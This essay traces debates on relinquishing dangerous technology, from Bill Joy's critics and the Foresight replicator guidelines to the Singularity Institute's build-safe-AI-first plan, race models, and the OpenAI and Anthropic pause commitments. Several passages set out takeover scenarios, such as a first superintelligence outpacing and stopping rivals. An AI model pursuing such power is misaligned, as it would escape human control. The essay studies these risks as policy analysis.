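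Kurzweil called this irrelevant. In their exchange, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he pointed out that people can see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make a self-replicating germ without foreseeing every use of biotechnology. He was right, and ignorance of the consequences is no better a reason to continue than to stop. Waiting for evidence is sensible when the first accident is likely to be small, but Joy feared accidents that nobody could contain. Dertouzos had a stronger argument about inevitability. He said there was no basis for asserting either that people would achieve machine intelligence or that they would not.

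In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and his collaborator Paul Duguid thought Joy had overlooked society's ability to slow a technology. They noted that enthusiasts in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, before protesters, regulators and worried neighbours drastically slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable only a year before Joy's essay, but since then consumers had organised boycotts and the seed company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

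In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they argued that optimists and pessimists about technology were making the same determinist mistake of predicting the future from the technology alone. They also thought that early replicators would be fragile and depend on special surroundings that people could control. They noted that rival and cooperating biotechnology laboratories constantly watched one another, which made it easier to prevent or trace a leak.

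Brown and Duguid's examples are evidence against inevitability, so they support Joy's case at least as much as they weaken it. Joy had complained that there were no brakes, but he also believed it was not too late to change course. He and his critics disagreed about whether ordinary social pressures would be enough. Boycotts work on companies that need customers, but would do little to stop a military laboratory or a terrorist. Brown and Duguid also reassured readers that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's command of language, a judgement that now looks wrong.

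### Would research go underground?

Kurzweil's best-known objection was that abandoning broad areas of technology would only push them underground, where development would continue without ethics or regulation and only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, published a similar argument in June 2000, saying that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it.

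The argument assumes that the evaders could finish the work alone. Suppose 10,000 equally capable groups would together develop a technology in five years, and a ban stops all but one of them. The remaining group would still need only five years if every group had been doing the whole job separately, but 50,000 years if they had been dividing the work equally, with no duplication. Most real cases lie in between, and progress in other fields would keep making the job easier. The underground argument is strong only when each group had been doing nearly the whole job itself.

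Joy's description of the technologies puts them near that extreme. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' May/June 2000 *Bulletin*, he wrote that technologies that are small, portable and usable by small groups are inherently harder to control. If knowledge alone is enough to build them, a ban has to cover work done even in private homes, so the feature that made them so frightening to Joy also made his remedy hard to enforce.

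Joy had a partial answer to Kurzweil's fear that a ban would give the underground a monopoly on expertise. He told Salon (2000) that companies with disastrous technologies in their laboratories would be difficult, but not inconceivable, to manage. He wanted to avoid reaching the point where "crazy people" could use those technologies. Terrorists may be able to copy a method that universities and companies have perfected, but few could invent it. A ban imposed while the work still needs well-equipped laboratories might therefore keep the underground from ever acquiring the expertise.

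The argument is much weaker for work that needs large, visible facilities. Jacobstein observed in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that governments can partly control nuclear technology by limiting access to fissile material, while mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere. A secret project that needs a huge plant or a scarce material must stay small to avoid detection, and is likely to be slow. Even Yudkowsky, who was prepared to take his project underground, thought the project might need hundreds of millions of dollars.

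A ban can fail even when the forbidden work is easy to see. A government can build a forbidden plant openly and dare others to stop it. Inspectors may also find a large building easily but be unable to tell whether the work inside is permitted, which was Joy's own worry about technologies with commercial uses. If a ban fails in these ways, governments and large companies will continue the work, so terrorists will not have a monopoly on it.

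### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up particular dangerous designs but continue with the rest of the field. He told Wired that this would not solve the problem by itself but would allow more time to develop defences. Max More accepted some voluntary relinquishment of this kind where a safer route existed, though he expected reckless developers to refuse. Vinge liked having degrees of relinquishment but warned against any kind that required enforcers who kept the forbidden technology for themselves.

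Kurzweil's chief example was a set of guidelines from the Foresight Institute. Freitas and Merkle write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the institute's members had discussed regulation throughout the 1990s. A workshop in Monterey, California, began drafting the guidelines in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making a machine depend on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They were also to encrypt any blueprint a machine carried, so that a copying error would scramble it and the machine could not evolve.

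The drafters modeled the guidelines on the rules biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They hoped companies would comply voluntarily, and that inspections and legal penalties might come later. They declined to endorse a treaty because they feared that only the United States and other rule-abiding countries would obey it. Joy joined a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance.

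By 2006 the drafters had concluded that nobody needed free-living replicators. Small specialised machines, arranged as in a factory, could do the manufacturing, and any one of them would be harmless if removed. This is redirection. Developers would give up little because the safer design does the same job, so it would be a weak test of whether people can give up something they badly want. Even this test has not taken place, because nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

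### What became of Joy's proposal

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences promised serious studies of the questions Joy had raised, but his call did not lead to a ban on nanotechnology or robotics research, and he never turned it into a detailed plan that rivals could have accepted, refused or cheated on. Shortly after leaving Sun, he told Reiss in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003) that he stood by everything in the essay. He had since written two book manuscripts. The first was a warning that he thought people no longer needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second proposed remedies, but he was holding it back because they did not satisfy him.

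Joy now wanted scientists to police themselves. He said the technologies would not stop themselves, so people should "give the good guys a head start". The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* agreed with the idea of a head start, which is close to what More had recommended in 2000.

By 2006 Joy had narrowed his proposal further. He told Huang, in *How much do we need to know?* (2006), that scientists should stop publishing the gene sequences of dangerous germs, and that companies should have to insure against catastrophe, so that the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. His venture capital firm had raised $200 million for vaccines, antiviral drugs and other defences against pandemics, although in 2000 he had written that such defences could not be ready in time.

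## Building safe AI first: the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom, 2001 to 2014

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as possible. According to the institute's 2024 history, the founders assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. Yudkowsky gave up this assumption when he began to work out how to give an AI good goals, and the institute turned to that problem around 2003. He had already started on it in 2001 with *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long paper for the institute about how to design a mind with benevolent goals, which he called a Friendly AI.

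Yudkowsky still expected somebody to build AI. In 2000 he had hoped AI would provide a rescue from the dangers of nanotechnology, but he now thought AI was dangerous too, and that any careless team might create it. The institute therefore planned to build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky summed up the reasoning behind the institute in a recorded talk: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us" (quoted in the comments on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, 2025).

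The institute later became less definite about this. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly improve themselves. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its new bylaws committed it to building a superhuman AI itself only "as necessary". Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, hoped that building one would not be necessary.

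People might reasonably object if a small group chose the goals of a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that. One of his reasons was to give people less cause to fight over who programmed the AI, since it would matter much less which team won if every team meant to build the same one.

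The institute did not turn against AI research when it realized that AI might be dangerous, partly because Yudkowsky doubted that governments could regulate AI usefully.

### Hibbard's proposal to regulate AI

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued with Yudkowsky about regulation for years. In May 2003 he complained that the institute ignored politics, and quoted a passage from *Creating Friendly AI* in which Yudkowsky expected any regulations that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". The argument continued on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list for people who were already comfortable with ideas like the Singularity. There Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no supporter of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would make a safe Singularity more likely.

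Hibbard proposed that any machine that could learn and perform more than about 10^15 operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. It would recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. The strict version of his plan allowed only a government project to build such machines, while a looser version also allowed licensed private teams, with inspectors working among them.

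He had also thought about enforcement. Chips are widespread but come from relatively few factories, so governments could require manufacturers to build in a mechanism that stopped powerful chips from working together in large numbers without a certificate. The police could recruit informers, because an ambitious project is hard to keep secret. Treaties could extend the system to other countries.

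The goal Hibbard wanted to make compulsory was a bad one. Yudkowsky later objected that a superintelligence trained to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. That risk would remain even if everyone obeyed Hibbard's law. The threshold would not have lasted either, since a single advanced AI chip can now perform about 10^15 simple operations per second. But Hibbard correctly predicted that advanced AI would first appear in enormous computing facilities that many people knew about. Companies now train their most capable systems in such facilities, which makes his idea of controlling the supply of chips look better than it did in 2003.

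Three years later, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) protested that a conference on the Singularity had no speaker in favour of regulation. James Hughes, whom Hibbard had suggested as a speaker, agreed that people discussing superintelligence had given regulation "too little attention". In another message that day, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react and, if not, how anyone would enforce a safe design without governments.

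### Why Yudkowsky's sorting of strategies disfavours bans

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). When he circulated a draft in June 2006, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI.

He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if a few people defect. A majority strategy needs most legislators, voters or countries. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task. He argued that the kind of strategy AI requires depends on what a single AI can do, and that people cannot choose this.

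| What a single AI can do | Cooperation needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Majority | Laws requiring researchers to report their safety plans |
| The first AI to pass some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is hostile, or stop hostile AIs if it is Friendly | Local | One team builds a Friendly AI first |
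| One hostile AI can destroy humanity, and no Friendly AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous | Nobody ever builds a hostile AI |

Yudkowsky thought it most likely that the first AI to pass a threshold would determine the future. One such threshold is the point at which each self-improvement triggers, on average, one more. If the average is 0.9994, one improvement starts a chain of about 1,700 before the chain ends. If the average is 1.0006, the chain can continue without limit. An AI that passed this point might become superintelligent within weeks, before any rival caught up.

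A blogger's *Book review* (2008) called the speeds in the chapter implausible but said the argument needed only a large advantage for whoever came first. That is fair, but the advantage still depends on speed. The leader must become powerful enough to stop its rivals before they catch up, so a six-month lead is no use if gaining that power takes five years.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could get so far ahead of the rest of the world. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, and MIRI later published the debate as a book. Hanson expected AI to improve through many contributions from many organisations. If he was right, building one safe AI would not protect anyone from the others, and laws and institutions would matter much more. Several companies have since stayed close together at the frontier, as Hanson's view would suggest, though Yudkowsky could reply that none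 has passed the threshold yet.

Yudkowsky classed speeding up a good technology as a local strategy, slowing down a bad one as a majority strategy, and giving one up altogether as a strategy that tends to need everyone to take part. He wrote that "Unanimous strategies are unworkable", so anyone who accepts his classification has already ruled out a ban on AI.

He thought a ban would need everyone's cooperation because people already had the materials for AI in their watches and dishwashers, and lacked only the knowledge to build it. Restricting supercomputers would not prevent AI indefinitely, he thought, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He would not have argued for such restrictions, but he would not have spent much effort fighting them, because he did not expect a Friendly AI project to need the largest machines.

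How many people would have to agree to a ban depends largely on how much equipment the research needs, as does the risk that banned research would go underground. If a dangerous AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, only the few governments that control the chip factories would have to agree.

Yudkowsky accepted that majority strategies sometimes work if their supporters have decades. He still preferred local ones, because he thought raising $100 million was far easier than achieving global political change. The comparison is unfair because the $100 million pays only for an attempt, while the political change is a finished result. He admitted that building a Friendly AI was extremely difficult, and that somebody would have to get it right on the first try, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard.

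He also kept his 1999 view that history had two possible endings. He admitted that the argument for it had holes, but suspected that humanity's practical alternatives were "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

### Bostrom on the order and the cost of delay

Bostrom had reached a similar position through different reasoning. In 2002 he argued that it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. He thought an imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but that a single breach could be fatal if the ban covered machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

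Since people could still affect the order in which technologies arrived, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for instance, this would mean speeding up vaccines and sensors and delaying germ weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be one of the technologies developed early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could meanwhile help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. The first part of this argument assumes that superintelligence will eventually arrive, which is not by itself a reason to hurry.

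In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by waiting to colonise space. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies contains 10^13 stars, that a computer drawing on one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that a human mind needs about 10^17. The supercluster could then support

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once

Each century of delay would therefore cost about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 every second. Even if only biological humans counted, the loss would exceed ten trillion possible lives a second.

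Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of the future that extinction would waste entirely. If the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of at least 1% of that time, or ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in ten million.

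Someone who accepted these values would have wanted to slow AI down for almost any gain in safety. They could still reject a slowdown if they thought it could not be achieved, or that other dangers would grow worse in the meantime. Bostrom held a version of both views in 2002. The belief that nobody could stop AI therefore strongly affected strategy for people who shared his values.

Bostrom pointed out that the calculation changes for anyone who cares mainly about people already alive. Those people would not survive a delay of ten million years, so on this view speed matters as well as safety.

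### A model of the race

The plan to build safe AI first was based on the assumption that other teams would be careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a small mathematical model to explore why even teams that feared a disaster might skimp on safety.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability decides the race, but when *µ* is small, a team can gain a lot by choosing less safety.

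Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

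*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. If *µ* and *e* both equal 1 and there are two teams, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%.

Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

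| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must take risks to stay ahead.

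Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to cut corners. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could share discoveries, merge or agree on common aims, and that friendlier teams might then agree to take more care than competition would allow. But in their model somebody always builds AI, because no team can abandon the race. So although the model can show how competition makes AI more dangerous, it can't show whether the teams could agree to stop.

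The model also poses a problem for anyone who hopes to make a race safer by joining it. With *µ* and enmity at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team increases the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The institute could have answered that it would be more careful than the identical teams in the model. But Wei Dai warns that people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless, so every new entrant might say the same.

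### Bostrom's later views on timing

Bostrom returned to these questions in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished dangers that last as long as humanity stays in a certain condition, such as the risk of nuclear war, from dangers that come with a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. Hurrying reduces the first kind by shortening people's exposure to it, but it does not reduce the second and may increase it by leaving less time to prepare. He therefore thought faster computer hardware was probably bad for AI safety.

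He also noticed a double standard in how scientists talk about inevitability. When a government proposes to cut funding for risky research, they protest that others will do the work anyway. They rarely make this argument when a government proposes to increase their funding, although it would equally imply that the extra money was wasted.

Bostrom expected a race to be worse if the competitors were numerous, hostile and evenly matched. His main remedy was collaboration, preferably begun early, before anyone knew who was ahead. He also proposed developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He did not propose a permanent ban. In a 2017 paper on openness in AI research, he argued that sharing results could keep rivals so close together that any leader who paused for safety would lose the lead.

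*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum 2014) treated forgoing AI as a real option. Baum compared the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which a desperate person might do but a comfortable person would refuse. If AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out without it, launching the AI might look reasonable. Baum concluded that reducing poverty and other dangers would also reduce the temptation to gamble on AI. He thought people might have to give up much of their computing technology to rule out an AI catastrophe, and left open whether they should.

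In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom likened developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette. He considered only the interests of people now alive. If they have about 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would let them live for 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

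That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it does not show that building it now is better than building it later, when it might be safer. Bostrom's fuller models allow for progress in safety, and under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly until the system is ready, then pause briefly before full deployment. He warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

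How long a delay is worth accepting for safety depends heavily on whose interests count. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. By a rough calculation, if superintelligence already had an 80% chance of going well, one extra percentage point of safety would justify less than two years of delay for people now alive. In *Astronomical Waste*, which also counts future people, the same percentage point justified a delay of ten million years.

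### What the institute's critics wanted it to study

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem of Friendly AI, "so our mission: just go do it". He added that the team that succeeded need not be MIRI, but it would have to care about safety from the start. He had little hope of handing safety methods to a careless project at the last moment.

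Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should plan to build its own AI or produce research for everyone to use. Steinhardt doubted that developers had to build safety in from the beginning. He thought more technical work would let developers add it later, while less would mean more effort persuading others to adopt it early. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody understood the inner workings of some of its parts, such as a vision system.

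Muehlhauser said he had moved from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013. He thought that nobody else would do the technical work, and that it attracted more capable people and more interest from universities. Other groups, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford, were now studying strategy.

People around the institute paid some attention to politics, but it was a small part of the work. Muehlhauser's series *AI Risk and Opportunity* listed the risk of an AI arms race among its open questions, and Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the race model, had written a short paper on AI arms control in 2009. *The problem of graceful deference*, by a researcher who took up decision theory largely because Yudkowsky was working on it, suggests that Yudkowsky's influence led the field to put too much into technical research.

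*International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay from this period, argued that governments might well build advanced AI first, which would make cooperation between them important. But its author worried that discussing an arms race too openly might accelerate one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who joined these discussions early, had objected to the institute's plan in 2004. He suggested that it instead publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and look into ways of making people more intelligent. Yudkowsky addressed the second idea in his chapter, arguing that human enhancement would probably arrive too late to help.

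In 2025 Dai argued that the plan had been bad even given what people knew at the time, because a small team working quickly and in secret could not get its work properly checked. He pointed out that experts had sometimes found flaws in published cryptographic systems years after others had supposedly proved them secure, even though anyone could inspect the proofs. A Friendly AI would be much harder to check, and far fewer people would be checking it.

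One commenter replied that these dangers were unavoidable. The commenter argued that superintelligence needed ideas rather than much computing power, so somebody would eventually build it, and that a large international project would probably do no better than the institute. The same assumption about computing had made a ban look hopeless in 2008. If that assumption is wrong, people had time to create better institutions for checking the work or preventing it.

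Dai also thought the plan had made it very difficult for people who wanted to pause AI to attract attention and money. Another commenter asked for evidence. It would be hard to find, because the claim concerns campaigns that never began. Dai could not recall the institute saying, while it pursued its own plan, that nobody should build AI. MIRI, which now wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, made policy one of its main objectives only in 2023.

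## Founding laboratories because others would: OpenAI and Anthropic

Some people on the edges of the Singularity Institute started companies. Shane Legg, who had posted on Yudkowsky's SL4 list, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do. That summer Legg and Hassabis spoke at the institute's annual conference, where they met Peter Thiel, who had donated to the institute and soon invested in DeepMind. In 2014 Google, one of the world's richest companies, bought DeepMind, the laboratory that seemed most likely to build AGI.

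### Altman's email to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could hire many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like startup employees.

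Altman's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise alone. Even if nobody could stop AI, persuading Google to be careful, or asking governments to regulate it, might have been better than giving it a competitor. Altman also had to believe that a new laboratory could overtake Google and would use the technology better. He asked only whether people could stop AI, though a second laboratory might affect how fast it arrived.

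Altman still saw a use for regulation. A month later, he and Musk discussed a letter calling for it, in an exchange that Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* takes from the court record. Altman wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way, then release the letter with a message about "what sort of constraints the world needs". Musk replied "Agree on all". Waiting might have made the letter more credible, since Altman would be asking for limits on his own project, but he would also have a laboratory to protect by the time he argued for any rules.

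In Altman's early plans, the laboratory's mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", according to the archive Tech Emails. Another email in the archive assured Musk that his colleagues shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Placing the technology in a nonprofit was a sensible response to that fear, but it did not remove the need to race, because the laboratory still intended to be first.

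### OpenAI's planned exit from the race

OpenAI opened in December 2015 and, according to Willison (2026), published a charter in April 2018. In the charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI expected that it would typically do this once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

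The promise gave OpenAI a way to leave the race, an option that the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model don't have. If OpenAI joined a careful leader, that leader would have one fewer rival and less reason to skimp on safety.

However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival deserved its help, at the moment when it had most to lose by helping. The promise would not apply to a careless rival, although that kind of rival makes a race most dangerous. It would also be hard to apply in a close race, where several laboratories might each have a good chance of success within two years. In the same charter, OpenAI committed itself to staying at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

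OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise, but it has stopped emphasising it. Not For Private Gain's *November update* concluded that the promise and the rest of the charter had survived OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) reported that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in the restructuring. Altman's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, does not include the promise. Altman instead expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, yet the charter was still on the company's website in August with the promise intact. The new wording could cover a joint slowdown by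 several laboratories, which the old promise did not, but it sets no conditions for when OpenAI must act and commits it to no specific action.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

In 2021 a group of senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people worried about powerful AI would build it. The company expected rapid progress to continue because AI systems had improved predictably as developers trained them with more computing power. It also thought that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well and that researchers could not find out without studying the largest models.

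Anthropic gave several reasons for this. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself using written principles. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence, which Anthropic expected to come only from the models themselves.

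This is a stronger argument than the one in Altman's email, because it explains what a new laboratory would contribute besides being an alternative to Google. But it still assumes that others will build large models, since otherwise there would be much less need to learn how to make them safe. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer progress slow enough to spread the transition over centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected to happen.

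The argument also supports staying near the frontier more than it supports leading. Outside researchers could do some of the work if other companies gave them access to models. Anthropic replied that somebody also had to put the latest safety research into real systems quickly, which requires an organisation that builds them. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the period before AI transforms society, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding.

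Anthropic admitted that its research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish work that made AI more capable, and that in 2022 it had kept the first version of Claude, its main model, for safety research instead of releasing it.

If safety proved impossible, Anthropic also planned to provide evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. If safety was very difficult but perhaps not impossible, those institutions might halt progress while research continued. These plans depend on coordination pessimism being false. Otherwise an alarm would achieve little, and Anthropic would have helped to advance a technology that it had shown to be unsafe.

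### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, and matched them with safeguards. If a model reached one of these capabilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait. The version in force in 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also read the earlier policy as a commitment to pause.

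Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, separating what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote that it could not commit by itself to the industry-wide standards. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

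The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Wait for the required safeguards | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead disappears |
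| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Wait for the required safeguards | Delay until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good |
| The race is close and some competitor cannot make a strong safety case | Wait for the required safeguards | No promise to delay |

The old policy was most valuable in the last of these situations, a close race, because that is when competition gives a company the most reason to take risks. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the promises do not cover, which allows a pause but does not require one. The sentence remains in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where the company describes the April changes as mostly clarifications.

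If several laboratories would each accept a delay provided that the others did, openly making that conditional promise might help them agree. But Anthropic's second condition requires strong evidence about every competitor, so one careless company can prevent it from being met. As a hypothetical example, if four competitors each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety case, the chance that all four could would be only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

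Critics objected to the change itself. One commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old text had clearly been unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said from the beginning that its commitment depended on other companies. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when under pressure to break it.

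Anthropic soon judged that it had met one of the thresholds, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes this judgment from a stock-market filing of 10 November. Anthropic based it on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

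### Amodei's argument that slowing down is "untenable"

In January 2026, a month before the policy changed, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He had read Bill Joy's essay when it came out and found it prescient, but did not accept relinquishment. He supported his position with several premises, which deserve separate answers.

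He began by writing that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from data and raw computation. He thought its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If the formula is that simple, nobody can protect the world by keeping it secret. But the more progress depends on raw computation rather than clever ideas, the more a government can slow it by controlling chips, at least until better methods reduce the number needed. In the remark about the transistor, he claimed only that powerful AI would eventually arrive, which doesn't rule out a delay.

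Amodei's next premise was that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". This is plausible when a single company drops out and the others carry on as before, because the gaps between the leading companies are small. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own strategy, which assumes that one company's example changes what the others do. If Anthropic can influence its rivals by adopting a safety measure, it might also influence them by slowing down.

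He then argued that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian states would keep going. He said that AI has great economic and military value, that there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement, and that he did not see how anyone could persuade those states to stop. This is his most serious premise, since a democratic country could lose a great deal by stopping alone, but he gave the least evidence for it. He appealed to the "last few years", which show that governments have been unwilling to restrain AI. He complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even simple measures. But governments never seriously tried to negotiate and verify a limit, so their record does not show that one would fail. Authoritarian rulers might also want a limit if they feared losing the race.

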